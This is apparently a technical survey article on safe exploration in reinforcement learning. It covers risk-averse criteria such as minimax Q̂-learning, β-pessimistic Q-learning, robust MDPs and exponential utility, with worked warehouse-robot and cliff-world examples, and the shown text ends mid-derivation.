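# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: early work on risk-averse objectives and discrete Markov decision processes

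## Learning by trial and error, and what can go wrong while learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave by acting and observing the rewards that follow. A walking robot or a lift controller, for example, tries an action without being shown the right one, receives a number that scores the immediate result, and adjusts its behavior. Safe exploration is the problem of preventing harm to the agent, and to the people and things around it, while it learns. A robot that has never been near a staircase has no data on stairs, and it could fall while collecting some.

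From the 1970s to the mid-2010s, researchers studied the problem mostly in small settings where the possible situations and actions fit in a table. Some changed the agent's objective so that bad outcomes counted for more than they would in an average. Others kept the objective and changed how the agent explores. García and Fernández (2015) used this distinction to organize the field in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They called the whole field safe reinforcement learning, a term that covers harm during learning, harm afterwards, or both.

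### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model of such a learner is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a table of transition probabilities, and a reward for each action in each state. For a delivery robot in a warehouse, the state could be the floor square it stands on, and the actions could be moves north, south, east and west. The transition probabilities allow for accidents. On a wet square, for example, a move north may end one square to the east one time in ten. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. When the states and actions are few enough to list, the MDP is discrete (or finite), and the agent can keep everything it learns in a table.

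A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, possibly at random. Running a policy produces a string of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return of that run is their discounted sum:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now adds 8.1. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, suggest reading γ as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or as a trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. The choice of γ can change which action is best. In a small example of theirs, three actions are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5 when γ is 0.9, so the second is best, but when γ is 0.2, the first is best. Discounting also makes distant disasters count for less. At γ = 0.9, a loss of 1,000 fifty steps ahead counts the same as an immediate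 loss of about 5.

Because chance enters the transitions, the return is a random quantity. The same policy, run twice from the same state, may yield 20 and then 0. Classical reinforcement learning judges a policy by the average over all such runs, the expected return, and by nothing else. This criterion is risk-neutral: it ignores how widely the returns spread and how bad the worst of them are. (García and Fernández use the word "return" for the expectation itself, so their formulas need some care.)

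### Three routes

A made-up example shows what the risk-neutral criterion leaves out. Suppose the warehouse robot can reach the loading bay by three routes. The steady route always gives a return of 8. The variable route gives 20 if its corridor is clear and 0 if it is blocked, which happens half the time, and the robot is undamaged either way. The fast route crosses an open ledge and gives 12 with probability 0.99, but otherwise the robot falls, earns 0 and is wrecked.

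| Route | Possible returns | Mean | Variance | Can the robot be lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 8 for certain | 8 | 0 | No |
| Variable | 20 or 0, equal chance | 10 | 100 | No |
| Fast | 12 (probability 0.99) or 0 (probability 0.01) | 11.88 | about 1.43 | Yes |

The mean of the fast route is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.99 × 0.12² + 0.01 × 11.88², or about 1.43. A risk-neutral robot takes the fast route because it has the highest mean. If the chance of falling were p, the fast route's mean would be 12(1 − p), which stays above the variable route's 10 until p reaches one in six. Variance doesn't identify the danger either, because the only route that can destroy the robot has about one-seventieth the variance of the harmless variable route.

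The designer could steer the risk-neutral robot away from the fast route by setting a larger penalty for a fall. A return of 0 leaves out all the deliveries the robot would have made later, and a robot that takes the fast route every day has about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred trips. If the penalty were more than 188, the mean return of the fast route would drop below 10, and the risk-neutral robot would switch to the variable route. It would never choose the steady route, whatever the penalty. Changing the penalty is reasonable when somebody knows both the odds of a fall and the right penalty. But a robot that is still learning has to find out the odds, and it can't learn from the penalty until it has fallen.

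### Q-learning

The best-known method for learning without a model of the transition probabilities is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action there and following a given policy afterwards. Q-learning aims to learn the Q-values of the best policy, because an agent that has them needs only to pick the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

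The agent starts with a table of guesses. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. Suppose the robot's current estimate for "go north" is 4, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. It goes north, receives a reward of r = −1 for using battery power, and arrives in a square whose best entry is 10. The new evidence is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The old estimate is 4 below this, and the robot corrects half the gap, so the entry becomes 6.

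A crash updates the table in the same way. Suppose a fall has a reward of −100 and ends the run, and the robot slips off the ledge the next time it goes north from that square. There is no future reward to add, so the entry changes from 6 to 6 + 0.5 × (−100 − 6) = −47. The table now marks the move as a bad one, but only after a robot has been lost.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the entries converge to the correct values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, learning rates shrink at a suitable pace and, above all, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. They concede that the last condition is strong, but add that under the random conditions of the theorem no method could be sure of finding the best policy with less. Taken literally, this condition means the robot has to step off the ledge again and again. Each trial does not have to begin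 where the last one ended, so the trials can be run in a simulator, or a technician can keep putting the robot back on its feet. A single machine operating alone has no simulator or technician to rely on.

The number of trials is large in practice too. Kaelbling and colleagues report that Q-learning took 531,000 steps to find the best policy in a maze of 3,277 squares. Prioritized sweeping, which also builds a model of the maze and spends extra computation on it, took 28,000. If the learner were a physical robot instead of a program in a simulated maze, each step would be a move that could go wrong.

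### How agents choose what to try

The Q-learning update doesn't specify which action to take next. If the agent always takes the action with the highest entry, it may never retry one that did badly once through bad luck. The agent therefore also has to try actions that look worse, and researchers have used several rules for this.

The simplest exploration rule is ε-greedy. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, and with probability ε it picks one at random. The rule doesn't distinguish among the inferior actions. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the agent takes the action with the entry of −47 about once in forty visits to that square, even though it has already learned that the action is ruinous. Over a hundred visits, the chance of at least one such step is about 92%.

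Softmax exploration, also known as Boltzmann exploration, distinguishes more between actions by choosing action a with probability proportional to e^(Q(s,a)/T). The choice is nearly random when the temperature T is high and nearly greedy when it is low. After the first crash this is an improvement, because the robot rarely chooses an action with a very low estimated value. But the rule ranks actions by their average return, so it has the same fault as the risk-neutral criterion. With perfect estimates of the three routes and T = 2, the robot would take the ledge route on about 65% of its trips, the variable route on 25% and the steady route on 9%.

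Another family of rules is optimistic. The agent treats whatever it has not tried as excellent until it has evidence to the contrary, which can make exploration much faster. In their survey, Kaelbling and colleagues describe a chain of n states, due to Whitehead, in which random exploration needs on the order of 2ⁿ steps to reach the goal even once. An agent that assumes every untried action leads straight to the goal needs only about n². With n = 20, that is roughly a million steps against four hundred, up to constant factors. They also remark that random exploration "might be dangerous", but move on immediately to its slowness. Researchers in 1996 probably tended to put speed ahead of danger in the same way.

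*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) presents an algorithm based on optimism, with a proven guarantee. The agent keeps a complete model of its world, most of which is made up at the start. An action counts as unknown in a given state until the agent has tried it there enough times. In the model, an unknown action gives the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state that gives the same reward forever. The agent computes the best plan for this model, follows it for a set number of steps and records which states it reaches. Once it has enough observations of an action, it replaces the assumed outcome with the observed frequencies and plans again.

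The proof considers two cases. In the first, the plan keeps the agent among actions it already knows. The model is close to correct about those actions and errs elsewhere only by overestimating the reward, so the agent must already be earning nearly the best possible reward. In the second, there is a sizeable probability that the plan will bring the agent to an unknown action, and the agent then learns something. Because the number of unknown actions is limited, the number of steps needed to reach a near-optimal average reward grows only polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the size of the problem.

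The number of observations R-max needs can be very large. For a world of 10 states, with plans of 10 steps, a top reward of 1 and a tolerated error of 0.1, the formula in the proof gives (4 × 10 × 10 × 1 / 0.1)³, or 64 billion trials of each action in each state. This is a worst-case figure, and anyone running the algorithm would set the number far lower. But if an action takes the robot off a ledge, even five trials are too many. Optimism is more dangerous than random exploration here, because the R-max model assigns the maximum reward to an untried step off the ledge. An R-max robot may therefore plan the shortest route over the edge, whereas an ε-greedy robot would step off by accident.

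### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Brafman and Tennenholtz allow for worlds with fatal mistakes by defining a policy's value as its value from the worst possible starting state. They justify this with the example of an agent that starts in a state where one action is right and any other leads to a very poor state. Without prior knowledge, no learner can know the right action on its first try, so it would be unfair to hold the learner to what that action would have earned. The argument is sound, but if the robot is wrecked in one of the states, the standard drops to what a wrecked robot can earn, and a robot that destroys itself early in learning still meets it. Brafman and Tennenholtz themselves consider their results "primarily interesting" where the agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity.

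Kearns and Singh, who invented E³, a forerunner of R-max, acknowledge the same point in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). They observe that an agent judged by its long-run average reward has time to make up for its "youthful mistakes", but one judged by discounted reward does not, because early losses carry the most weight. For the discounted case, they therefore give a weaker guarantee that the agent will stop with a policy that is nearly the best available from the state it is then in. An agent that has wrecked itself still meets this guarantee, because no policy available to it is better than any other.

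Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption when it rarely holds in problems of practical interest. Their example is a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own from a crash. The criticism seems right for physical machines. It is also a problem for the theory, because the efficiency results were the main reason to prefer optimistic exploration. García and Fernández make the general complaint that most exploration methods are "blind to the risk of actions".

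### Safe in the end, or safe all along

One aim is for the agent's final policy to be safe, and another is for the agent to do no serious harm while learning it. The two are easy to confuse, and early papers often treated them as one.

A grid world in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), shows that two methods can perform differently during learning and still reach the same final policy. A cliff runs along one side of the grid. Each ordinary move gives a reward of −1, and stepping over the edge gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. With ε-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1, Q-learning finds the shortest path, which runs right beside the cliff, but the agent keeps falling off because some of its moves are random. Sarsa updates its Q-values using the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one. Its Q-values therefore reflect the risk of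 random moves, and it learns a longer path, well away from the edge, and collects more reward during learning. If ε shrinks gradually to zero, both methods end with the short path by the cliff, so comparing only their final policies would not reveal the difference.

A worst-case criterion may produce a very cautious final policy even if the agent crashed dozens of times while learning it, and an agent that hardly explores may do no harm but remain poor at its task. The choice of performance measure therefore matters. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that an algorithm that reaches the best policy quickly may incur unnecessarily large penalties on the way. They prefer to measure regret, the expected reward lost by learning instead of behaving optimally from the first step. Regret counts mistakes whenever they occur, which is an improvement on evaluating only the final policy. However, it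 is still an average, and the weight it gives a crash depends on the penalty the designer chose. García and Fernández note that the 2009 reinforcement learning competition, which included a helicopter control task, scored performance only after the learning phase.

### Known odds and unknown odds

The other distinction is between two sources of danger. Inherent uncertainty is chance in the environment that remains even when the agent knows all the probabilities. For example, a robot that has taken the variable route ten thousand times still cannot tell whether the next trip will yield 20 or 0. Parameter uncertainty is ignorance of the probabilities themselves, and it shrinks as data accumulate.

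The fast route involves both inherent uncertainty, because a fall is a matter of chance, and parameter uncertainty, because a new robot does not know that the chance is one in a hundred. If the robot makes fifty trial trips, the probability that it never falls is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. In that case, every trip will have earned 12, more than the steady route. Such a record would not be very surprising even if the true risk were 5%, since it would still occur about 8% of the time. To estimate the risk better, the robot needs more trips, but each one risks a fall, and the chance of at least one fall in a hundred trips is 63%.

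The two kinds of uncertainty call for different remedies. The designer can address inherent uncertainty by changing the criterion, so that the agent gives up some average return for a narrower spread or a better worst case. This requires no further data, provided the probabilities are right. To handle parameter uncertainty, the agent can plan for the least favourable probabilities consistent with its data, or use outside knowledge, such as a map, a simulator or a person who has seen the ledge. A method built for one kind may do little about the other. For example, an agent that weighs bad outcomes heavily will still take the fast route if its data contain no bad outcomes.

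The main works are Howard and Matheson (1972), Heger (1994), Clouse (1997), Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), Gaskett (2003), Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), Hans and colleagues (2008), Abbeel and colleagues (2010), Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), García and Fernández (2015), Achiam and colleagues (2017) and Dalal and colleagues (2018).

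## Judging a policy by its worst outcome

The minimax criterion replaces the average return with the lowest return that a policy can produce. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it for learning agents. Most researchers in the field then judged policies by expected total cost, and Heger warned that the expected value can be "treacherous" as a basis for decisions. He worked with costs, so his agent minimizes the maximum cost, which explains the name. With rewards, the agent maximizes the minimum return:

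max over policies π of [ min of R over all runs that can occur under π ]

García and Fernández reproduce an example of Heger's with three states and two policies. The first policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but sometimes yields only 44 + 2γ. The second always yields 310 + 2γ. A risk-neutral agent picks the first because its expected return is one unit higher. A minimax agent picks the second, giving up about a third of one percent of the expected return to avoid the risk of getting 266 units less.

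The minimax choice seems better for an agent that gets only one run. If the agent had a thousand runs and could tolerate some bad ones, the first policy would make more sense because its extra unit per run would add up. The case for minimax is therefore strongest when even one bad run would be unacceptable.

The criterion also requires less knowledge than an average does, because the designer needs to know which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. In the warehouse example, the lowest returns are 8 for the steady route and 0 for both the variable and fast routes, so the minimax robot takes the steady route whether the chance of a fall is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. The exact penalty for a fall doesn't matter either, as long as it leaves the return below 8. However, the criterion ranks the other two routes equally, because a blocked corridor and a wrecked robot both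 earn 0.

### Learning the worst case from experience

Heger's learning method, Q̂-learning, is the minimax counterpart of Q-learning. To see where its update comes from, suppose first that the agent knows every possible outcome of every action. The worst-case value of action a in state s is what the agent can still secure if chance delivers the worst next state and the agent then acts as well as it can:

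Q̂(s, a) = min over possible outcomes (r, s′) of [ r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

The minimum is over the outcomes the environment may produce, and the maximum is over the actions the agent may choose afterwards. If the agent has a complete list of outcomes, it can fill in the table by applying this equation to each entry repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. This method is dynamic programming, and Heger gave algorithms of this kind for the minimax criterion.

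A learner without such a list sees one outcome at a time. It can still find the minimum by keeping the lowest figure so far, which gives the Q̂-learning update:

Q̂(s, a) ← min [ Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

There is no learning rate because the agent doesn't average anything. Suppose the warehouse robot crosses a wet square three times, with γ = 0.9, a reward of −1 per move and a starting entry of 10. On the first and third crossings it reaches a square whose best entry is 10, but on the second it slips into a square whose best entry is 5. The table compares the result with ordinary Q-learning at a learning rate of 0.5.

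| Crossing | New evidence | Q-learning entry | Q̂-learning entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 10 | 10 |
| 1 (no slip) | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 (slip) | −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 | 6.25 | 3.5 |
| 3 (no slip) | 8 | 7.125 | 3.5 |

The Q-learning entry recovers after the slip. The Q̂-learning entry only ever falls, and it stops at the worst outcome the robot has met.

The starting values must be at least as high as the true worst-case values, because no experience can raise an entry that starts too low. A safe choice is the highest possible reward divided by 1 − γ, which is the return from earning that reward forever. If the highest reward is 1 and γ is 0.9, every entry can start at 10. The entries then come down towards the correct values and never drop below them. García and Fernández describe Q̂ as essentially a lower bound on value, but this is true only of the finished table, since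 early entries may be far too high.

The agent also needs to experience the worst outcome of each action it relies on. Once may not be enough, because the update uses the next state's current entries, which may still be too high. If an outcome has a probability of 1%, the agent needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the probability is 0.1%, it needs about 3,000.

In the three-route example, the robot has to be destroyed before Q̂-learning can learn to avoid the ledge. Suppose the robot starts all three entries at 20 and always takes the route with the highest entry. The steady route's entry drops to 8 on the first trip. The variable route's entry drops to 0 the first time the corridor is blocked. The fast route's entry drops to 12 after one successful crossing and stays there, so from then on the robot crosses the ledge every day until it falls. A replacement robot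 given a copy of the table will always take the steady route. Q̂-learning reaches this cautious policy through reckless exploration because the high starting entries make the learner optimistic.

Another weakness of a running minimum is that its entries can never rise. One faulty sensor reading can lower an entry permanently, and so can a real hazard that somebody later removes. If a technician puts a railing along the ledge, the entry for the fast route stays at 0.

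García and Fernández report that Jiang and colleagues (1998) combined Q̂-learning with state aggregation, in which similar states share one table entry, and gave a convergence theory for it. When a neural network or another approximation replaces the table, convergence to the correct values is no longer certain. In *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, Heger (1996) analyzed how much performance an agent can lose by acting on approximate values, under both the usual criterion and minimax.

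### When very rare events decide everything

Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, call the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive" because it counts severe events in full even if they are so rare that they may never happen. For example, suppose a fourth route gives 1,000 on all but one trip in a million, and 7 on that one trip. A minimax robot would still choose the steady route, which gives 8.

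The criterion also doesn't account for how likely the worst outcome is. If one route wrecks the robot once in a hundred trips and another once in a million, and a wreck yields the same return on both, minimax ranks them equally. When every action carries some remote chance of disaster, the criterion gives the robot no basis for choosing the safer ones.

Gaskett (2003) tested Q̂-learning on a stochastic version of Sutton and Barto's cliff world, in which moves can randomly go astray. The agent, which always took the action with the highest Q̂ value, learned to jump off the cliff from the starting square and never reached the goal. On any path, a slip could eventually take it over the edge, so the worst case always ended in a fall, and walking first only added penalties for the extra steps.

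We use the textbook rewards of −1 for a move and −100 for a fall, and assume that a fall ends the run. Without discounting, jumping immediately gives −100 and three moves followed by a fall give −103, so jumping has the better worst case. Discounting can reverse this. At γ = 0.9, one move followed by a fall gives −1 − 0.9 × 100 = −91, so delaying the fall is better. With these rewards, jumping immediately is better only when γ is above 0.99.

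Gaskett found the opposite fault when the agent explored with ε-greedy: Q̂-learning settled on a path very close to the edge. This is probably because the update takes the maximum over the agent's next actions, so it doesn't account for the random moves that ε-greedy adds. A random step over the edge lowers the entry for that step but not the entry for walking up to the edge.

Gaskett concluded that the minimax criterion suits little besides games against an opponent. Unlike a wet floor, an opponent deliberately looks for the most harmful move. His experiment is strong evidence against using the criterion when no policy can rule out disaster. It is weaker evidence against using it in problems like the three routes, where one policy avoids the disaster altogether and the minimax agent finds it.

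### Ignoring the rarest outcomes

Heger also proposed a milder criterion, the α-value. The designer picks a small probability α (unrelated to the learning rate), and the agent ignores a policy's lowest returns as long as their total probability is less than α. The α-value is the lowest return that remains. A similar quantity in finance is called value-at-risk.

With α at 5%, the steady route is still worth 8 and the variable route 0, because the probability of a blocked corridor is well above 5%. The fast route is worth 12, because its only bad outcome, a fall, has a probability of 1% and is ignored. The robot therefore takes the fast route, the only one that can destroy it. With α at 0.5%, the fall counts again and the robot goes back to the steady route. The choice depends on whether the designer sets α above or below 1%, but a robot that is still learning hasn't yet learned the probability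 of a fall.

The α-value also doesn't depend on how bad the ignored outcomes are. The fast route is worth 12 at the 5% level whether a fall makes the robot miss one delivery or burns down the warehouse. This makes the criterion a poor fit for rare catastrophes, although it addresses the objection that extremely rare events shouldn't decide everything.

Another difficulty arises when the robot makes several trips in one run. Suppose a run has eight trips and no discounting, and a fall ends the run but the robot keeps what it has earned. Eight trips by the steady route earn 64. If the robot plans to take the ledge every time, it has a 4.9% chance of falling within the first five trips, and the agent ignores those runs. The worst run that still counts is a fall on the sixth trip, after five successful crossings, which earns 60. At the same 5% level, always taking the steady route is therefore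 now better than always taking the ledge, but a mixed plan is better than both. If the robot takes the ledge for the first five trips and the steady route for the last three, it earns 84 unless it falls, and the chance of a fall is still only 4.9%.

The best action on a given trip therefore depends on both the robot's position and how much of the permitted risk it has already used. An ordinary table with one entry per state and action doesn't record the risk already used. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (2024) addresses this problem for quantile criteria, which include value-at-risk. It breaks the problem into steps that can be solved by dynamic programming, then uses them to derive a Q-learning algorithm that is guaranteed to converge without known transition probabilities. In the paper's tabular experiments, the algorithm converged to the dynamic programming solution and did better than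 earlier algorithms.

### Allowing for a bad next action

Gaskett's own remedy, β-pessimistic Q-learning, keeps the averaging of ordinary Q-learning but changes the assumption about what the agent will do next. Writing b for the degree of pessimism, between 0 and 1, the update is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ ( (1 − b) max Q(s′, a′) + b min Q(s′, a′) ) − Q(s, a) ]

(García and Fernández omit the final subtraction from the rule, presumably by mistake, because the entries would never settle without it.) At b = 0 the rule is ordinary Q-learning. As b rises, the agent gives more weight to the worst action available in the next state. The mixture follows Hurwicz's criterion, an older rule in decision theory for weighing the best outcome against the worst.

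Suppose the robot can move either to a square on the edge of a cliff, where the best entry is 10 and the worst is −100, or to a square further in, where the best is 9 and the worst is 7. Each move has a reward of −1, and γ is 0.9. With b = 0, the edge square gives a target of 8 and the inner square gives 7.1, so the robot walks along the edge. With b = 0.1, the edge square gives −1 + 0.9 × (9 − 10) = −1.9 and the inner square gives 6.92. The robot then stays away from the cliff, with the kind of caution that Q̂-learning lacked under ε-greedy exploration.

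If b is too large, the agent again becomes too pessimistic. García and Fernández report that with b = 0.5 Gaskett's agent was about as pessimistic as the Q̂-learning agent, although it sometimes reached the goal. The pessimism accumulates from square to square. At γ = 0.9 and b = 0.5, a worst entry of −100 contributes −45 to the entry one move earlier. If that earlier entry is also the worst in its square, it contributes about −20 to the one before it. With b = 0.1, these contributions are −9 and about −0.8.

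Heger's criterion takes the minimum over chance outcomes and assumes that the agent will choose well, while Gaskett's takes the minimum over the agent's own next actions and averages over chance outcomes. The two therefore differ even at b = 1, the case García and Fernández treat as the minimax algorithm. In the three-route example, the robot has no further choice after picking a route, so b has no effect and β-pessimistic Q-learning compares the averages of 8, 10 and 11.88. It picks the ledge even at b = 1, whereas Heger's criterion picks the steady route.

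Later papers sometimes confuse Heger's algorithm with Gaskett's. *SQT* (2024) introduces Heger's algorithm by describing an adversary who may take control in the next state, which is closer to Gaskett's idea. It also writes the update for costs and labels the minimum over next actions as the pessimistic part, but that minimum selects the agent's best action. The pessimism comes from the outer maximum, which keeps the highest cost seen so far.

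Gaskett's idea of mixing an optimistic target with a pessimistic one appears again in *Balanced Q-learning* (2021), which includes a test on a cliff world with the textbook rewards and ε-greedy exploration. Visit counts for each square showed that the balanced agent tended to keep away from the edge during learning, while the standard Q-learning agent took the shortest path beside it.

### Planning for the worst probabilities

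So far the worst case has concerned chance, or the agent's own mistakes. Parameter uncertainty calls for a different worst case, taken over the transition probabilities themselves. An agent that plans as though its estimates were exact may choose a policy that looks excellent only because of an error in them. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) and, separately, Iyengar addressed this with the robust MDP, in which the designer replaces the single table of transition probabilities with a set of tables that might be true. This is the uncertainty set, P. The agent picks the policy whose expected return is highest under the least favorable member of the set:

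max over policies π of [ min over models p in P of the expected return of π under p ]

A robust agent still averages over random outcomes within each model. It can therefore accept a gamble with known odds, such as the variable route, that a minimax agent in Heger's sense would refuse.

A single backup is the step in which the agent calculates an action's value from the values of the states it may lead to. Suppose an action may lead to two states, worth 10 and 0, with estimated probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Without the immediate reward and the discount, the action's ordinary value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. If the estimated probabilities may each be off by up to 0.1, the worst case moves 0.1 from the better state to the worse one, so the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2 and the value drops to 8.

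A small shift matters more over many steps. If the robot needs ten such steps in a row to succeed, its chance of success is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, under the estimated probabilities and 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, under the shifted ones. If the set allows shifts of any size, the whole probability moves to the worse state and the value is 0, as it would be under Heger's criterion. A larger set therefore moves the agent from ordinary planning toward full minimax. One kind of robust MDP is mathematically equivalent to an MDP with a risk-averse exponential utility, which penalizes the spread of returns.

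To plan many steps ahead, the agent repeats this backup for every state:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

This is the robust Bellman equation. V(s) is the best robust value available from state s, and P(s, a) is the set of possible transition probabilities for that state and action alone. When γ is below 1, repeated backups converge to a single solution, as in an ordinary MDP. Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that, for sets built from standard statistical measures of fit, the extra minimization adds almost no computation.

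The equation is valid only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the others. Otherwise the agent cannot take the minimum one square at a time, because the model that is worst for one square may not be the worst for another. It would have to compare complete models over the whole run, which is computationally intractable in general.

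Separation makes the agent more pessimistic than its knowledge justifies. For example, a robot might know that a warehouse floor tilts either east or west. It loses 4 in square A if the floor tilts east, 4 in square B if the floor tilts west, and nothing otherwise, so crossing both squares loses exactly 4 either way. But a separable set lets the floor tilt east under A and west under B at the same time, so the robust agent plans for a loss of 8.

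The uncertainty set can shrink as data accumulate, unlike Heger's worst case. Suppose the odds of the variable route are known and the robot has crossed the ledge n times without falling. The set could include every fall probability that gives this record at least a 5% chance. After ten crossings, the set extends to a fall probability of about 26%, so the fast route's robust value is 8.9, below the variable route's 10. After seventeen, the limit is about 16%, the robust value is just over 10, and the robot switches to the ledge.

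A robust robot that starts with no data would never make those crossings. Its set includes certain destruction, so it would take the variable route every day and learn nothing about the ledge. The data would have to come from somewhere else, and seventeen trial crossings at the true risk of 1% carry a 16% chance of losing a robot. Robust planning protects an agent from acting on poor estimates but doesn't give it a safe way to improve them.

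*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) deals with this by giving the agent a mentor, to whom it hands some decisions. The agent takes complete models of the world, starting with the most probable, until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, and maximizes expected reward under the worst of them. Because each candidate is a complete model, the worst case can't combine an eastward tilt in one square with a westward tilt in the next, but the simple state-by-state backup no longer applies.

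Recent work has moved from computing robust policies for a given uncertainty set to learning them from experience. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) studies a learner that uses one continuous stream of experience and an uncertainty set defined by the chi-square distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The analysis bounds the learner's error after a finite number of steps, whereas older convergence proofs such as Watkins and Dayan's concern only the limit. It also covers agents that compute values as weighted sums of features instead of looking them up in a table.

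One of its experiments uses a small cliff world with four cliff squares, rewards of −0.01 for a move, −1 for a fall and +1 for reaching the goal, and γ = 0.9. It compares the learned values with a high-accuracy solution from robust dynamic programming. The ordinary Q-learning baseline runs for up to six million moves, and the agent starts again after each fall. The guarantee covers the accuracy of the learned values, so it does not limit the number of falls during learning.

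*Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a method that maximizes the return averaged over the uncertain models, rather than the return under the worst one. The method repeatedly adjusts the weights on the models, never making the policy worse from one round to the next, until it reaches a local maximum. Averaging instead of minimizing can change the robot's route. Suppose the chance of falling from the ledge is either 1% or 25%, with equal probability, so that the ledge is worth 11.88 under the first model and 9 under the second. A robot that averages values the ledge at 10.44 and takes it, while a robust robot values it at 9 and takes the variable route.

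## Trading average return against its spread

An agent can also treat variability as a cost, accepting a wider spread of returns only when the average rises enough to pay for it. Howard and Matheson (1972) gave this idea its classical form for MDPs. Their agent maximizes an exponential utility:

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

Here E is the average over runs, and β sets the agent's attitude to risk. A negative β makes the agent risk-averse and a positive one makes it risk-seeking. As β approaches zero, the formula approaches the ordinary expected return. The formula gives a certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed return that the agent would consider as good as the uncertain one. García and Fernández write that a positive β implies risk aversion, but in the formula they print, which is the same as this one, a positive β makes the agent risk-seeking.

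The table applies the criterion to the three warehouse routes. The last column uses a common approximation based on the mean and variance.

| β | Steady | Variable | Fast | Fast, approximated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 8 | 5.66 | 11.77 | 11.81 |
| −0.5 | 8 | 1.39 | 8.77 | 11.52 |
| −1 | 8 | 0.69 | 4.60 | 11.17 |

At β = −0.5, the average of exp(βR) on the fast route is 0.99 × e⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 1, or 0.01245. The logarithm of this is −4.386, and dividing by −0.5 gives 8.77. A fall has only a 1% probability but contributes 0.01 of the 0.01245, or about 80% of the average. The robot takes the fast route until β drops to about −0.56, and the steady route below that. As β goes to minus infinity, the worst outcome contributes the whole average and the criterion becomes minimax.

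### From exponential utility to variance

The approximation comes from expanding the exponential for small β:

exp(βR) = 1 + βR + β²R²/2 + …

Averaging over runs replaces R with E[R] and R² with E[R²]. Since log(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + …, the logarithm of the average is

βE[R] + (β²/2)(E[R²] − E[R]²) + …

The bracket is the variance. Dividing by β gives

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)] = E[R] + (β/2) Var(R) + terms of order β²

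When β is negative, each unit of variance lowers the agent's objective by |β|/2. *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (2019) trains investment policies for a portfolio problem at four levels of risk aversion. The more risk-averse policies have returns with a lower variance but also a lower mean.

The expansion is accurate only when β times the possible loss is small. For the fast route at β = −0.5, the product is 6, and the approximation gives 11.52 when the true value is 8.77. The next term, which measures how lopsided the returns are, subtracts another 0.70, but the estimate is still about 2 too high. A robot that relied only on the mean and variance would keep crossing the ledge until β reached about −5.4, nearly ten times the true switching point. The approximation therefore fails for rare, large losses, which matter most for safety.

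### Why discounting changes the policy over time

Discounting creates a different problem for exponential utility. Write the return as R = r₀ + γR₁, where R₁ is the return counted from the next step. Then

exp(βR) = exp(βr₀) × exp(βγR₁)

At the next step, the agent judges R₁ with the parameter βγ instead of β. After t steps the parameter is βγᵗ, so the agent becomes less and less risk-averse.

Suppose β = −1 and γ = 0.9. If the robot chooses among the three routes at the start of a run, it values the fast route at 4.60 and takes the steady one. If it reaches the same choice after six steps, its effective parameter is −0.53. It now values the fast route at 8.37 and takes it, although the ledge is no safer than before.

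The best action therefore depends on the time as well as the state, but an ordinary Q-table doesn't include the time. In the 1998 conference version of *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Neuneier and Mihatsch cited this as a reason to abandon exponential utility. They also asserted that nobody could formulate a model-free algorithm for exponential utility, one that learns from experience without transition probabilities.

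García and Fernández name Borkar (2002) as a notable exception. Borkar derived a form of Q-learning for exponential utility by dropping the discount factor and judging a policy by its long-run performance per step. Without discounting, β stays the same throughout, and the exponential of a sum of rewards is a product of exponentials. Let W(s, a) be the average of exp(βR) when the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. For a risk-averse agent, a lower W is better, so

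W(s, a) = E[ exp(βr) min W(s′, a′) ]

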